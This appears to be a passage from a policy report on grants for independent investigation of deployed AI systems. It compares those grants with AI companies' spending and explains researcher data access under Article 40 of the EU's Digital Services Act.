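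The Fund also invited proposals from 24 existing grantees and renewed funding for 14 of them for two years, with a total of €1.8 million. Eight of the 14 can receive the money as core funding. In the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, one grantee, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, says its earlier grant enabled it to hire more full-time staff.

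The renewed grants average about €129,000, or €64,000 a year. That would cover about four-fifths of the annual cost of one person, based on the €78,600 per person implied by Lighthouse Reports' accounts.

Four of the renewed grants clearly pay for examining systems in use:

- Algorithm Audit has €179,400, mainly to build and test a method for evaluating the chatbots through which public bodies answer citizens.
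- Civio, a Spanish newsroom, has €77,000 to investigate the algorithms of Spain's public administration and to go to court for more openness about them.
- Homo Digitalis has €118,500 to build a public register of AI systems that the authorities use in Greece and to report on border and policing technology.
- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' Enforce unit has €200,000, partly to investigate how Irish public bodies buy and use AI.

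These four grants total €574,900, or 32% of the round. Investigation receives at most that much, because the same grants also pay for advocacy and work with regulators. Most of the other grants pay for lobbying on legislation, work on technical standards, or training. One helps investigators indirectly by giving the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German legal non-profit, €105,000 for a centre that helps other groups turn research findings into legal action.

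All four investigative grants concern governments' systems, although Algorithm Audit will also work on discrimination by private systems. A group that wanted to monitor ChatGPT or Gemini would find little precedent in this round.

The Fund also gives existing grantees small extra sums. Several groups used its €10,000 Collective Action Fund to work together on biometric surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. Grantees can also ask for €5,000 for training or staff wellbeing, and 29 did so in 2025. The European AI & Society Fund's summer 2026 *Call for proposals* moved away from investigation, offering grants of up to €150,000, from a total of €2 million, to groups developing new ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

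Civitates serves the same small field, so a decision by either fund to change its priorities could affect several investigators at once.

### How much demand goes unmet

The €2 million accountability round gives the best available measure of demand for this kind of funding. European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations* reports that the open call drew 325 proposals requesting a total of €46 million. The Fund could support 15 of them, which amounted to 4.6% of the proposals and 4.3% of the money requested. The total requested was more than three times what the Fund has ever awarded.

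The average request was about €142,000, close to the average award of €133,000. The Fund could have reached more groups with smaller grants, but one much below €133,000 would not cover the cost of employing one person for a year.

The €44 million figure overstates how much AI investigation in Europe is waiting for a funder, because most of the proposals were for softer measures, such as writing ethical frameworks or raising awareness of AI's harms. Only 44% mentioned a legal framework, although the programme was meant to make regulation work. Most proposals concerned governments' use of AI, and few addressed companies' systems. Some applicants may also have found money elsewhere, and a funder with unlimited money would still have rejected some proposals.

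The Fund gives two possible reasons why there were few legal proposals: the laws were new, or applicants lacked legal and technical expertise. Three-quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations whose main work is not technology. A disability charity may know whom a benefits algorithm has harmed but have nobody who can test the algorithm. More grant money would help such a charity only if it could hire a technical partner, but the Fund noticed that many applicants had teamed up with organisations much like themselves.

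Existing grantees did much better, winning renewals for 14 of 24 proposals (58%). They had already passed one selection, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of difficulty. An organisation that loses its grant may still have to compete again in a round like the one in which 310 proposals failed.

### Grants for journalists

Among grants for investigating AI, those for reporters have the widest geographical reach. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism non-profit, offers AI reporting grants to staff and freelance journalists anywhere in the world. The grants cover direct costs but not salaries or equipment, according to *AI Reporting Grants*, a 2025 listing on an effective altruism website.

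A grant like this suits a newsroom that already pays its reporters, but it would not cover Lighthouse's largest cost, its staff. After publication, the Pulitzer Center's *Impact Initiative Grant Program* also offers past grantees up to $5,000 to bring their findings to people who can act on them, for instance at a legislative hearing. AI accountability is one of the eligible topics, and projects must finish by 30 June 2027.

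The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American non-profit, pays for reporters' time. *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026) describes grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for experienced journalists worldwide, which can cover any reporting cost. CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism* lists another round with a deadline in July 2026. At Lighthouse's rate, $20,000 would pay for somewhat less than three months of one person's work. That is enough for a single story, but the testing alone took eight months in the Amsterdam investigation.

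Tarbell also pays people to join newsrooms. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme of three months' training and nine months' work as a reporter, which a newsroom may be able to extend by another year. Salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000. The partner newsrooms are in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong, and Tarbell seldom sponsors visas.

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole teams. It planned to distribute $10 million for journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, though selected projects could receive several million (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell's earlier grants totaled about $400,000 over four years.

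The first two grants were $250,000 to the team covering power and influence at National Public Radio (NPR), the American broadcaster, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a show NPR is launching with two technology journalists. The show may explain AI well to a large audience, but its twice-weekly schedule leaves little room for months of testing. The two grants are only 7% of the $10 million, too little to show how Tarbell will spend the rest.

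Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists the priorities for the new grants, which include accountability reporting on the companies that build the most advanced AI, investigations of their lobbying, incident reports, AI policy, China and the labour market. Governments' own algorithms are not on the list, although government and military use of AI is a named subject for the smaller reporting grants. A reporter investigating a city's welfare model might therefore be eligible for $20,000 but find it harder to get $200,000.

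Tarbell's priorities are close to those of its donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $23.1 million of this, or 89%. Its AI grants have mainly funded work on catastrophic risks, such as advanced systems escaping human control. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is also concerned about these risks, gave another 8%.

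Tarbell has received more from one donor than the European AI & Society Fund has awarded to all its grantees since 2020. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. The newsrooms keep control of editorial decisions. These rules address interference in particular stories, but not whether donors influence what reporters choose to investigate.

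Large funders with an interest in AI do not necessarily fund investigators. In summer 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals worth $10 million to $30 million in total, with individual grants of up to $10 million. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) describes the purpose as improving health and economic outcomes in a world that AI may transform. A non-profit that tests chatbots for errors might not qualify.

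Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, have much of their money in AI, but gives no figures for either man's holdings. If Chen is right, a fall in AI companies' share prices could reduce grants to the people who scrutinise those companies.

### Grants paid for by AI companies

AI companies have paid for some outside research on AI systems like theirs. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million, mainly to develop better ways of testing advanced models. These methods can also help people who investigate deployed systems, but a grant to develop a test is different from a grant to run it on a product every month and publish the results.

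OpenAI's larger programmes help organisations use AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, launched its People-First AI Fund with $50 million in 2025 and added another $50 million in 2026. The foundation's *Committing to communities* set a July deadline for the second round and opened it to organisations that pass grants on to others. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 American non-profits the foundation selected, which provide community services, arts or local journalism. The average grant is about $307,000.

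The OpenAI Foundation's grants are unrestricted, and grantees may use any company's AI products or none. These terms are better than most investigators get, and a local newsroom could legally spend the money on testing ChatGPT. But the foundation chose organisations that wanted to explore how AI could help their work, such as a legal charity piloting AI tools for taking on clients and a jazz workshop planning a searchable concert archive. A newsroom that hopes for a third round of grants may also hesitate to spend the money on work that could embarrass the foundation.

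OpenAI also supports fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which helps local news organisations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reports that half of the latest gift is cash and half is product credits. A newsroom can use the credits to build an archive search tool or send test questions to ChatGPT, but not to pay a reporter or a lawyer.

Anthropic has promised far more through a public benefit fund, announced in October 2026, that will hold 5% of its shares. That stake would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and may give money to non-profits or directly to groups of people. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic named AI's effects on the labour market as one possible use and ruled out spending on lobbying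 or political campaigns. Anthropic has not announced a programme within the fund for outside scrutiny of its products.

Some money from Anthropic's staff already reaches evaluators, including Transluce. Early employees could have their donations matched three to one, and the company says about half its staff take part in donation matching. Donors choose the recipients themselves, so this money comes with fewer formal conditions than a corporate grant, but recipients cannot apply for it through an open call or count on receiving it again.

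### Why a one-year grant cannot sustain monitoring

Suppose a non-profit wins a one-year project grant of €133,000 to monitor what Quill tells people about elections. In the first three months it hires two people, who write 200 questions and translate them into six languages. This costs about €39,000 at Lighthouse's rate. In month four they ask Quill each question five times in each language. Checking the 6,000 answers at five minutes each takes 500 hours, or about €20,000 in staff time.

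Quill's maker then replaces the model every three months, starting in month five. The team repeats the test after each of the year's three updates. The four rounds cost €80,000, which leaves €14,000 for writing up the results. At the end of the year, the non-profit publishes a useful report on four versions of Quill, and the grant ends.

The next update comes in month 14, when there is no money for another round and both researchers have taken other jobs. The non-profit applies for a second grant. Quill's maker updates the model again in month 17, and the grant arrives in month 19. The new team runs the old questions and finds that errors about postal voting have doubled since month 11. The company has withdrawn the version it released in month 14, so the team cannot tell which update was responsible, and the errors may have been misleading voters for five months.

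Spending less in the first year, for instance by having an AI model check most of the answers, would not have solved the problem, because the grant would still have ended in month 12. Some funders will extend a closing date if money is left over, but the team would need to know in advance that its funder would agree.

A longer grant of the same size would not be enough either. Over two years, set-up, one initial round and seven repeats would cost about €199,000, excluding the cost of writing reports. The European AI & Society Fund's two-year renewals average €129,000. Only the Irish Council for Civil Liberties received as much as €200,000, and that grant also has to pay for its work with regulators. Humanity AI's three-year grants of up to $1 million would be large enough and long enough, but the rule against funding research alone would exclude a project that only monitored Quill.

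Core funding does not end when a project does, as long as the funder renews it. With it, the non-profit could keep one person to maintain the questions and software between updates, and bring in others when a new version appeared. AI Forensics' quick study of Grok also depended on core grants. However, the funder cannot know in advance what the money will produce. If Quill's maker released no updates for a year, the non-profit might have little to publish.

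### The main programmes compared

The averages and shares in this table come from the calculations above. "Project" includes grants for a named purpose.

| Programme | Source of the money | Size and length | Core or project | Who can apply | Investigation of deployed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, first grants | Ten US foundations | $500,000 each, plus $3m for AI Civics | Project | Chosen before the open call | 6% clearly for it |
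| Humanity AI, open call | Ten US foundations | $75,000–$1m, up to three years | Project | US charities | Audits eligible, research alone excluded |
| European AI & Society Fund, accountability round | 18 partners, including US foundations | €133,000 on average | Project | Open call in Europe | Eligible, alongside legal work and advocacy |
| European AI & Society Fund, renewals | As above | €129,000 on average, two years | Core for up to eight of 14 | Existing grantees | At most about a third |
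| Pulitzer Center, reporting grants | Foundations, including MacArthur | Direct costs, no salaries or equipment | Project | Journalists worldwide | Yes |
| Tarbell Center, reporting grants | 89% Coefficient Giving | $1,000–$20,000 | Project | Journalists worldwide | Yes |
| Tarbell Center, fellowships | As above | Salary of $75,000–$135,000, one year | Salary | People able to work in the US, Britain or Hong Kong | Depends on the newsroom |
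| Tarbell Center, institutional grants | As above | Usually $50,000–$500,000 | Project | Newsrooms and media ventures | Eligible, alongside explanation and policy coverage |
| People-First AI Fund | OpenAI Foundation | $307,000 on average | Core | US non-profits | Allowed, but not the purpose |

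## How large is this funding beside what AI companies spend?

A year's funding for outside scrutiny is between about 0.002% and more than 60% of what AI companies spend in a year, depending on which grants and which spending are counted. In the most direct comparison, funding for investigating deployed systems comes to about $1 for every $11,000 of the total costs of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Counting the grants

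Humanity AI's pledged $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, though much of it will pay for things other than scrutiny. Of the five priorities in the MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, only the one on security mentions holding the people who build and deploy AI to high standards. Adding the European AI & Society Fund and Tarbell's new journalism grants would raise the yearly figure by only about $16 million, so $100 million is a reasonable round estimate for public-interest grants on AI.

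An estimated $11 million goes to investigating deployed systems, rounded to $10 million in the calculations below. Only 6% of Humanity AI's first grants were clearly for such work, and 6% of $100 million is $6 million. AlgorithmWatch's grants and Lighthouse Reports' journalism spending came to €4.4 million in 2025, or about $5 million at $1.15 to the euro.

This estimate is rough. It includes Lighthouse's reporting on subjects other than AI and may count a grant twice if an American foundation's money reached a European newsroom. It leaves out AI Forensics and academics whose universities pay their salaries. The true figure could be $5 million or $30 million.

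### Counting the companies' spending

Anthropic's costs are public because the company is preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for July to September, up from $10.6 billion in the previous quarter. For the first nine months of 2026, *Anthropic*, Sacra's profile for investors, reports revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. This implies costs of about $34.5 billion, or about $46 billion a year at that rate.

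About $2 billion of the third-quarter costs was an accounting charge for matching employees' donations to charity. That is about four times Humanity AI's five-year pledge, although the donations can go to charities of any kind.

OpenAI publishes less, but Zitron obtained its audited accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that they show $34 billion of costs in 2025, including $19.2 billion for research and development and $5.7 billion for sales and marketing. The Financial Times reported the same total, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

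OpenAI's costs have since doubled. CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives revenue of $12.4 billion and operating losses of $21.6 billion for the first half of 2026. These figures imply costs of $34 billion in six months, a rate of $68 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) gives a lower number because cash burn counts only spending beyond the cash a company takes in.

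Google and Meta are harder to use in this comparison because most of their costs have nothing to do with chatbots. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported total costs of $238 billion in its 2024 annual report, and Meta reported $95 billion. These totals overstate what the companies spent on AI, but both companies have grown since then, so their total spending is now higher.

In the most recent figure for research and development alone, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $34 billion a year, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026).

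Spending on internal safety work is the hardest to find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers only a single week, and converting its percentage to dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's computing spending goes to research and development. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including the cost of serving customers. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. The annual figure would be $0.6 billion if the research share were a quarter, and $1.8 billion if it were three-quarters.

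That range excludes the salaries of safety staff. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the 6% does not measure the company's whole safety effort. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor figures like this one.

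Political spending is much smaller. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million that year. The total, about $157 million, excludes Google, Microsoft and several other campaign groups but includes Meta's lobbying on subjects unrelated to AI.

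The 2026 total was probably higher, because it was an election year. Not all of the money went to opposing regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### The ratio

| Company spending in a year | Amount | $100m of public-interest grants | $10m for investigating deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta | $447bn | 0.02% | 0.002% |
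| Total costs of Anthropic and OpenAI | $114bn | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| OpenAI's research and development | $34bn | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Computing for Anthropic's safety work (rough guess) | $1.2bn | 8% | 0.8% |
| US lobbying and campaign money (partial count) | $157m | 64% | 6% |

The second row is the best guide to overall scale, since nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI do concerns AI. Its main weakness is the estimate of funding for investigations. If the two companies spend 30% more than the table shows, the share falls from 0.009% to 0.007%, but if investigators receive $30 million, it rises to 0.026%. A proper count of the grants would therefore help more than more precise company accounts.

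The last row shows that foundations' money is of roughly the same order of magnitude as the industry's political money. But American charities may not support candidates, and the law limits how much they can lobby. The $10 million that pays for investigations is also only a small part of what the foundations give.

The gap is widening. Funding of $100 million a year would have equalled 0.8% of OpenAI's costs in 2024 and 0.3% in 2025, and equals 0.15% at its early 2026 rate of spending. Sacra reports that Anthropic has signed contracts committing it to spend about $447.5 billion before 2031. Humanity AI's pledge, which covers much the same period, is about 0.1% of that.

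### Does higher spending create more to check?

Much of AI companies' spending goes on capacity, so their costs can grow faster than the work of checking their systems, and a falling ratio of scrutiny funding to company spending need not be worrying. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If the maker of Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, buys four times as much computing to serve four times as many users, asking Quill 200 election questions costs the same as before.

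Investigators do have more to test when AI companies' spending leads to new products. Besides its chatbot, Anthropic now offers a coding tool, editable documents and slides, a design tool, a security scanner and a service for running AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents also take longer to test than chatbots. An investigator can check a chatbot's answer about polling dates just by reading it, but testing an agent that manages email means setting up an account, filling it with realistic messages and then looking through everything the agent changed.

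So the work of independent scrutiny grows with the number of products, updates and languages, probably more slowly than AI companies' spending. A missed fault does more harm when a product has more users, but the test that would find it costs no more.

### Competition for staff

Companies' wealth affects investigators more directly when the two compete for staff. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes colleagues leaving posts at Stanford and the University of Texas, and warns that the expertise needed to govern AI is concentrating inside the companies. Frazier and a co-author chose to stay in universities, so they are not neutral. Their examples also do not show how many people have left.

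The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, about eleven times the highest salary in Tarbell's journalism fellowships, which is $135,000. Lighthouse spends even less per person. A few very highly paid researchers may raise OpenAI's average well above what most of its staff receive, and the shares can lose value. Even so, a non-profit that paid one person a tenth of that average would use most of a typical European grant.

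Investigators do not need to outbid OpenAI for every hire. A reporter who is good at finding former employees, or a lawyer who knows freedom-of-information law, gets fewer offers from AI companies than a machine-learning engineer does. Staff shortages are likely to be worst among people who can build testing software, analyse a model's errors and judge whether a company's technical explanation is true. Many teams need only one or two such people, but losing one can stop the work.

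Some of these people accept lower pay because they distrust the companies or want to publish freely. That helps non-profits recruit, but it is risky to rely on this for a programme that has to last ten years, particularly when staff have children or high rents.

### Why small sums can still go a long way

Testing a chatbot costs far less than making one, because investigators don't need to build their own model to find out whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong date. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron believes was mostly the cost of training models. Checking the answers from a year of weekly election tests on Quill in six languages would cost about €240,000, less than 1/38,000 of that amount.

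A small team can also expose a large fault, as AI Forensics did with Grok's images. But successful investigations are poor evidence that funding is adequate, because faults nobody had the money to look for go unrecorded. A fault that produces shocking public images is also easier to find than one that makes private medical advice slightly worse for some patients.

AI tools are making tests cheaper still. Suppose a model marks the year's 62,400 answers, reading 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writing 200 for each. At the prices Sacra lists for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, this would cost about $250. If people then checked one answer in ten, the staff cost would fall to about €24,000.

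The saving depends on the marking model being reliable. If it misses errors that Quill makes, people will find only those that fall in their one-in-ten sample. They would need to test the marking model on answers with known errors first, and again whenever its maker changed it. Investigators might also prefer not to have a company's model mark that company's products.

Companies use the same tools, and often better ones. According to Frazier, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, and company staff use models months ahead of those available to the public. So AI can make each test cheaper without helping investigators keep up with the number of new products.

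### What other industries spend on checking

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a yearly budget of about $7 billion, or about 0.2% of the more than $3.5 trillion Americans spend each year on the products it oversees. The industrial company General Electric paid its auditor, KPMG, about $143 million for 2017, or 0.12% of General Electric's $122 billion revenue.

At their 2026 rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $69 billion a year. The two percentages of that revenue come to $83 million and $138 million a year. Humanity AI's average of $100 million is between those amounts. The $10 million for investigating deployed systems is about a tenth of what the percentages give.

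But neither the FDA nor KPMG is a civil society organization. The FDA is a regulator that can inspect factories and keep a drug off the market, so its budget should be compared with what governments spend on overseeing AI. KPMG worked for General Electric and saw its internal records, so it is closer to Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on that arrangement. That is about 0.45% of its current yearly revenue, nearly four times the share that General Electric paid KPMG.

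Costly checking can also fail. In 2020 General Electric paid $200 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about its profits and insurance losses, in a period that included 2017. A large audit may find errors that no reporter could see, but it may also miss something that a reporter with one good source would find.

### How much work the money could buy

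The ratio shows that investigators have very little money compared with the companies they examine, but not how much they need. A better start would be to list the work and price it. Without AI marking, $10 million would pay for checking about 36 tests of the size planned for Quill's election answers. That is roughly enough to follow seven chatbots on five subjects, such as elections, medicine and benefits, in six languages. The EU alone has 24 official languages, and this budget would leave nothing for image generators, agents, governments' own algorithms, lawyers or investigations that find nothing.

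Even that calculation assumes investigators can buy what they need. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. A team with a much larger budget couldn't produce that estimate by asking Claude millions of questions, because the estimate depends on Anthropic's customer records.

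## What can researchers obtain under the EU's Digital Services Act?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest online services. Article 40(12) covers publicly visible data, such as posts, which researchers request from the company. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds, such as records of what each user saw, and a national authority has to approve the researchers first. Applications for non-public data opened in late October 2025, but the best evidence suggests that nobody had received any by mid-September 2026.

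Both routes apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. There were 28 at the end of August 2026, and Anthropic's Claude was not among them. The law does not cover governments' own systems, so Article 40 would not help a newsroom investigating a welfare model like Amsterdam's.

The research must also concern a systemic risk, which is one of the large-scale harms that the DSA lists. These include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Studies of wrong polling dates, sexualised images of real people or worse medical advice for some patients would qualify, but a study of how well a chatbot writes computer code probably would not.

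### Public data

Researchers can request public data without belonging to a university. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, keep the data secure, and request only the data the study needs. The company must then give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

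The company runs the application process and decides who meets the conditions. Researchers who think it has wrongly refused them can complain to the Commission or to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA. The Commission does not rule on individual cases, but it can treat complaints as evidence that a company is systematically breaking the law. National authorities seldom act on DSA complaints of any kind. In Germany, 26 of the 2,033 formal complaints in 2025 led to proceedings and none led to a fine, according to PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer* (2026).

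This route is most useful for studying AI systems whose output is public. Full access to X's public data, for example, would have let AI Forensics count Grok's images instead of estimating shares from an incomplete collection. The route is much less useful for studying private conversations with a chatbot.

Researchers had poor results from the companies' access programmes before the vetted route opened. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that 27 of them had used such a programme. Of those 27, two received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it, and nine received none.

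The Commission has pursued the public-data duty furthest against X. In July 2024 it preliminarily found that X was failing to give researchers access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, involving X's advertising archive and blue ticks. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026. This was two years after the preliminary finding, and X still had to carry out the plan.

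AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, avoided a ruling on the point by making commitments that include giving researchers access to public data. The Commission made these commitments binding in June 2025. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also in breach. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which covers the period up to the end of August, lists no fines against either company.

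Some researchers are testing the duty by making joint requests. In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and a research group that tracks Article 40 asked six large platforms to send regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country to more than 20 research organisations. A joint request spares each organisation from negotiating alone, and if the platforms respond differently, the Commission can compare their answers.

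### How a request for non-public data works

Suppose the search engine containing Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, has 60 million users in the EU and a European base in Dublin. A team at a Dutch university wants to know how often Quill gives real users the wrong polling date, which outside testing cannot show.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure for requesting data. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also request data that the catalogue leaves out. The Commission's examples include individual users' viewing histories, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of companies' pre-release tests of new features. The Dutch team might request a random sample of election questions with Quill's answers, and the date of every change to the model.

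The catalogues have not been much help so far. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them underdeveloped and superficial in a conference talk that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Search engines are a particular problem because outsiders know less about how they organise their data than about how social networks do.

The team applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch regulator or to the Irish one. The Irish regulator makes the decision in both cases, since the company is established in Ireland, and an assessment by the Dutch regulator would only be advice. In 2025 Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers to common questions, each applicant must:

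- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose the funding of the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data
- need the data, and need it for the period requested
- study a systemic risk in the EU, or a company's measures against one
- promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

If the application succeeds, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data. The request states when access must begin and end and how the company must provide the data. The regulator also publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

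The company cannot simply refuse, but it can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, such as different data or a safer way of providing the same data. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

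A company that disagrees with the regulator's answer can ask for mediation, which the company must pay for. The regulator may decline to take part, and the outcome does not bind it. If the two sides fail to agree, the regulator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any time.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, extendable with reasons |
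| Request for changes | Company | 15 days |
| Decision on the changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appointing a mediator and starting | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Both | 40 working days |

If every stage took the full time shown, the process would take about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. If the company raised no objection, the team could have its answer in about four months. Quill's maker may have replaced the model once or twice by then, but this matters less than it would in outside testing because the team can ask for records of what earlier versions told people.

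The regulator also decides how the team accesses the data. It can have the company send files, or require the team to work inside a secure computer system that prevents anyone from copying the data and is run by the company or a third party. The system's operator must log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the study. The company must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and it may not restrict standard analytical software unless the reasoned request permits it.

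Data protection law is less of an obstacle here than it was for Lighthouse Reports in Amsterdam. The delegated act treats a reasoned request as a legal obligation on the company, which gives the company a lawful basis for sharing the personal data specified in the request. The researchers still need their own lawful basis and must show they have assessed the risks to users.

Approval covers a single study by the people named in the application. They may not show the data to other researchers or to journal reviewers. They must submit a new application to add a colleague, extend their access or use the data to answer another question. A team that wanted to compare Quill with a chatbot in a second search engine would have to apply twice. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026) points out that the regulator continues to monitor compliance with the terms and can withdraw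 access.

These rules suit a study with a definite question and an end date, but they are awkward for continuous monitoring. A non-profit that wanted to follow Quill's election answers for years would have to keep applying, and a gap between approvals could leave it without access just before a vote.

### Who counts as a research organisation

The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is to conduct scientific research, or to educate people and conduct research as part of that. The organisation must operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to its results.

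Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, states that civil society organisations may qualify under the DSA if they conduct scientific research mainly to support their public-interest mission. Bruns, summarising the Weller talk, writes that only researchers at academic institutions can apply, but the regulator decides most of the cases. AI Forensics, which exists to investigate platforms and publishes its methods, would have a good argument for qualifying, and a stronger one than a campaign group that occasionally commissions a survey.

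A newsroom will find it harder to get access, even if it is a non-profit, because its primary goal is journalism. Individual journalists may still qualify, because the delegated act accepts an employment contract with a research organisation "or any other form of legal association". A university could perhaps make a reporter a visiting fellow and name the reporter in its application. Otherwise the newsroom has to wait for the university to publish.

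The reporter would also have to be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and the Irish regulator says that disclosing such an interest is not enough. This could exclude a newspaper's employee from a study of how chatbots affect newspapers' traffic. A university team that takes $200,000 from Quill's maker could also be refused data about Quill, although journals often accept such payments if they are declared.

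### Which AI systems Article 40 covers

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The company has until the end of December to comply, so researchers can start requesting its data under Article 40 in January 2027. They will apply to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland.

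A chatbot can count as a search engine under EU law. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls the chatbot a "hybrid service", which answers users' questions partly by searching the web. The legal definition of a search engine, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, includes services that return results "in any format", so written answers can qualify as well as lists of links.

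OpenAI could challenge the designation, but the EU's General Court has rejected similar challenges by Amazon, the clothing retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Amazon and Zalando have appealed.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million figure counts only users of ChatGPT's search function. If somebody asks when the polls close and ChatGPT looks it up on the web, the exchange is plainly search. But somebody could spend an hour telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts without triggering a search, and that conversation may fall outside the designated service even though mental well-being is on the DSA's list of risks.

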